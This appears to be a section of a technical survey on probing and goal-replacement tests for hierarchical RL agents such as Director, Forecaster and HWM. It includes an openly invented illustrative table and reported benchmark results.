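An imagined goal has no true location or inventory to compare with a probe's output. The probe therefore has to learn from states for which the simulator supplies the true values:

1. Run the trained agent and save one row per manager decision, with the current state, the goal, and the true values of the variables at that moment and over the next few hundred steps.
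2. Pass ordinary states through the goal autoencoder and fit probes for inventory, location and pose to its output. Goals come from the same decoder, so these are the most similar vectors with known values.
3. On held-out episodes, compare these probes with ones fitted to the original states. If pose is recoverable from the original states but not from the autoencoder's output, the 24-bit code has probably lost it, and goals cannot specify it reliably.
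4. Apply the probes to the goals.
5. For each saved state, sample about 100 codes from the manager and 100 random codes, and compare the spread of the decoded values.

The last step gives a simple measure of how tightly the manager specifies a variable $y$:

$$\kappa_y = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{z \sim \text{manager}}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{z \sim \text{random}}(\hat y)}.$$

A kappa near 1 means the manager's goals nearly always contain the same value, and a kappa near 0 means the value varies as much as it does in random goals. This is a reasonable test because the training objective for Director's manager includes a bonus for randomness, which favours choosing at random where the choice does not affect the reward.

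The table gives invented results for one moment in Crafter:

| Variable | Current value | Mean in the manager's goals | Spread in the manager's goals | Spread in random goals | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Horizontal location | 20 | 22 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Health | 9 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.98 |

These goals specify more wood but not a location. Health is harder to interpret, because the manager may have learned that goals with high health lead to more reward, or its goals may just resemble the current state. Repeating the measurement when health is low would help distinguish these explanations, since a manager that selects for health should then choose goals with more health than the current state.

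A random code made by drawing all eight choices independently may be a combination that no real state would have, and the goal decoder's output may then be meaningless. Encoding randomly chosen past states gives a safer baseline.

### Whether and when the agent reaches a goal

To check whether the agent reaches a goal, a researcher can compare the goal's decoded value with what happens afterwards. If the decoded value is five units of wood, the time to reach the goal is the number of steps until the agent has five. An agent wandering through a maze will eventually reach many places by chance, so the researcher should also compare each trajectory with goals from other episodes. The agent should reach its own goals sooner and more often than it reaches the goals from other episodes.

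In normal use, the manager sets a new goal every eight steps, so the agent may fail to reach a distant goal only because the manager replaced it too soon. Holding one goal for several hundred steps avoids this and gives an estimate of how far away it is. The worker should be able to pursue a goal for that long, because its training includes an estimate of the rewards it would earn beyond eight steps if the goal stayed the same.

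The worker's own reward is a poor measure of success. Suppose the current state and goal vectors have the same length and are identical except for a part that makes up 10% of their squared length, where they are unrelated. The reward is then about 0.9 before the agent moves. If that part contains the location, the agent can have a reward of 0.9 without having made any progress toward the goal.

Researchers can still use the reward to measure which variables the worker has a reason to match. They could set up the same Crafter scene with two and five units of wood, compute the state for each, and compare the rewards under a goal that contains five units. If the rewards hardly differ, the worker has little incentive to collect the extra wood, however accurately a probe can read the amount from the goal.

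### Replacing the goal

The manager's probabilities for choosing each goal depend only on the current state, so a goal cannot contain more information about the present situation than that state does, but it can contain more about the future. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the manager chooses left or right at random. The goal predicts the robot's turn better than the current state does. If the manager always chooses left at that junction, both predict the turn equally well, and observation alone cannot show whether the worker turned left because of the goal or would have done so anyway.

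Replacing the goal can settle this:

1. Save the simulator and the RSSM state at a manager decision.
2. Continue with the manager's goal, holding it fixed, and record the location, inventory and pose.
3. Return to the saved moment and continue with a different goal, using the same random numbers.
4. Repeat with a random goal, and with the goal autoencoder's version of the current state, which should make the agent stay roughly where it is.

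To test a single variable, such as the amount of wood, the researcher can create two simulator states that differ only in that variable and pass both through the goal autoencoder. If the probes show that the resulting goals still differ in wood and little else, any difference in behaviour comes from the wood.

The result depends on how long the replacement lasts. Changing one goal in Ant Maze alters only 0.16 seconds of behaviour, and the manager's next goal may undo the effect. Holding the new goal for longer shows what the worker can do with it. Replacing every goal in an episode shows how much the task depends on the manager.

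Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of Director whose worker receives the task reward as well as the goal reward. Replacing goals should hurt performance less in that version, because the worker can learn part of the task by itself.

### Goals at fixed distances

Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, ran a partial replacement test on an agent derived from Director. They argue that Director's manager has trouble selecting precise nearby goals because nothing restricts goals to a certain distance or to states the worker can reach. Their agent has five goal modules. Four each learn from pairs of states a fixed number of steps apart (8, 16, 32 or 64) and produce a goal at that distance from the current state. The fifth has no limit on distance, like Director's autoencoder. The manager learns which module to use, and the worker keeps each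 goal for eight steps whatever its distance.

After training, they forced the agent to use a single module throughout. The table shows average rewards over 100 runs for four of the eight tasks:

| Goals used | Walker walk | Quadruped run | Cheetah run | Hopper hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's choice of module | 967 | 900 | 861 | 497 |
| Random choice of module | 961 | 855 | 729 | 394 |
| 64 steps ahead | 965 | 887 | 784 | 461 |
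| 32 steps ahead | 962 | 895 | 687 | 433 |
| 16 steps ahead | 958 | 749 | 483 | 221 |
| 8 steps ahead | 953 | 298 | 544 | 165 |
| No limit on distance | 952 | 842 | 846 | 401 |

The worker and the world model are the same in every row, so the differences come from the goals. On Walker walk, the choice of module hardly matters, which suggests that many different goals are good enough to keep the robot walking. On the other three tasks it matters a lot. The poor results for goals 8 steps ahead may partly reflect limited training, because the manager's policy for each module trains only when the manager selects that module.

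The last row complicates the explanation for Director's weaknesses. Director scored 435 on Cheetah run, but the unlimited module scored 846 in the new agent. Goals without a distance limit can therefore work well on this task if the rest of the agent has trained with a mixture of goals. The benefit seems to come largely from training, and less from the goals available afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues also grouped the visited states into clusters and found that the manager selected the same module for 60% of the states in a cluster, on average. They compare this with a chance level of 20%, which is correct only if the manager uses all five modules equally often. A manager that selected one module 60% of the time would score at least 60% even if its choice had nothing to do with the state. In any case, this measures which distance the manager selects, not what the goals contain.

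Another successor, *DHP* (2025), instead changes the training signal to a discrete reward based on whether states are reachable. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report probe scores for the content of Director-style goals.

### Forecaster's predicted outcomes

Director's manager does not predict what will happen after it sets a goal. Jiralerspong, Khetarpal and colleagues (2023), in *Forecaster*, added a model that does:

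$$f(s_t, g) \rightarrow (s_{t+8},\, r),$$

where $r$ is the total reward over the eight steps. The agent samples several goals from the manager, predicts where each would lead, samples further goals from those predicted states, and so builds a tree of possible futures. It then adopts the first goal on the path with the highest predicted reward. Forecaster learned about as fast as Director in a small Ant Maze and needed less experience in a medium one. The experiments measure rewards, not the content of the goals.

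Forecaster is easier to probe than Director because its prediction can be checked against what happens. A researcher can decode the location from the goal, from the predicted state and from the state the agent reaches eight steps later. For a distant goal, the predicted location should lie part of the way along the route. If the predicted location always matches the goal, the model has wrongly learned to predict that the agent reaches every goal in eight steps.

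This check is especially useful because the description of the tree search is ambiguous. In the main text, the model predicts the result of following a goal for eight steps, but the pseudocode uses the goal itself as the manager's predicted state.

### Predicted subgoals in a shared latent space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced HWM, which uses an upper planner instead of a manager policy. This planner searches over compressed actions, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for a lower planner. Both levels share one latent space, unlike those of H-JEPA, so one probe fitted to encoded images can read states, subgoals and final goals.

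Subgoals may lose fast detail even in a shared latent space. If the pose of a robot's legs is unpredictable over the upper predictor's step, the prediction with the lowest average error is a compromise between the possible poses. The model would still represent the present pose, so a probe could recover it from every encoded state but not from the predicted subgoals. To test this, a researcher would give the upper predictor recorded actions and compare the probe's error on the resulting predictions with its error on the encoded images from the same moments.

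*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* includes a probe that decodes the agent's coordinates from latent states, and uses it to plot planned routes through mazes. The examples are all successful plans, and the paper does not report the probe's error. Decoding a few hundred plans and counting how many cross a wall would be a small extension of this method.

The number of values in a compressed action also affects the subgoals. In experiments with a robot arm, plans were usually valid with four or more values, but the subgoals became harder for the lower planner to reach when there were too many. Subgoals from smaller compressed actions produced decoded images that were blurrier but often still showed contact with an object or the direction of movement. Probes for contact, gripper opening and hand position could measure which of these the subgoals retain at each size.

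### Replacement tests in HWM

The robot-arm experiments also include a goal-replacement test. The arm had to pick up an object and put it in another place, given only an image of the final scene. The table shows how often it succeeded in 50 trials per object:

| Subgoals for the lower planner | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted by the upper level | 70% | 60% |
| Images prepared by the researchers | 80% | 80% |

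The prepared images showed the arm at the point of grasping the object. The lower planner could evidently do most of the task once it had a suitable subgoal, so its own world model was not the main obstacle. The difference in results between predicted and prepared subgoals is less certain. The 50 trials were five attempts at each of ten arrangements, and attempts at the same arrangement nearly always had the same outcome. The ten-point difference for the cup therefore amounts to about one arrangement.

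Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, carried out the closest published test to the one proposed above for Director. They used the version of HWM released with H-JEPA, whose subgoals lie 10 environment steps ahead. They kept its encoder, both predictors and the lower planner fixed, and replaced the upper planner's search with a small network. The network learned from recorded trajectories to produce subgoals that resemble the states that actually came next. Success rates, averaged over three world models with 50 tasks per environment, were:

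| Source of subgoals | Cube | Push-T | FourRoomDistractors | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWM's search | 51.3% | 48.7% | 72.0% | 35.3% |
| Learned network | 70.4% | 48.7% | 100.0% | 71.1% |
| Points on a straight line to the goal | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Cube, changing one subgoal per episode raised the success rate from 4.7% to 70.4%. Each episode lasts 30 steps, and the planning schedule uses an upper-level subgoal only for the first 10. After that, the lower planner aims directly for the final goal.

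The straight-line subgoals are points between the current latent state and the goal's latent state. They may fail because the line passes through a wall, or because a point halfway between two latent states does not correspond to any real situation. Replacing each point with the nearest recorded state would help separate these explanations.

The right subgoal also depends on the agent's current state. When Xiang and Liu removed the current state from the network's input, success on AntMaze fell from 70.7% to 2.0% with one of the three world models. On Cube, it fell from 68.7% to only 52.0%.

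These replacements swap whole states, so they do not show which variable made the difference. In AntMaze, a variant of the leg-pose swap suggested for H-JEPA's goals could help. A researcher would decode the location from each of the network's subgoals, place a simulated robot there in several poses, and use the encoded states as new subgoals. If success stayed about the same across poses, the lower planner would need only the location.
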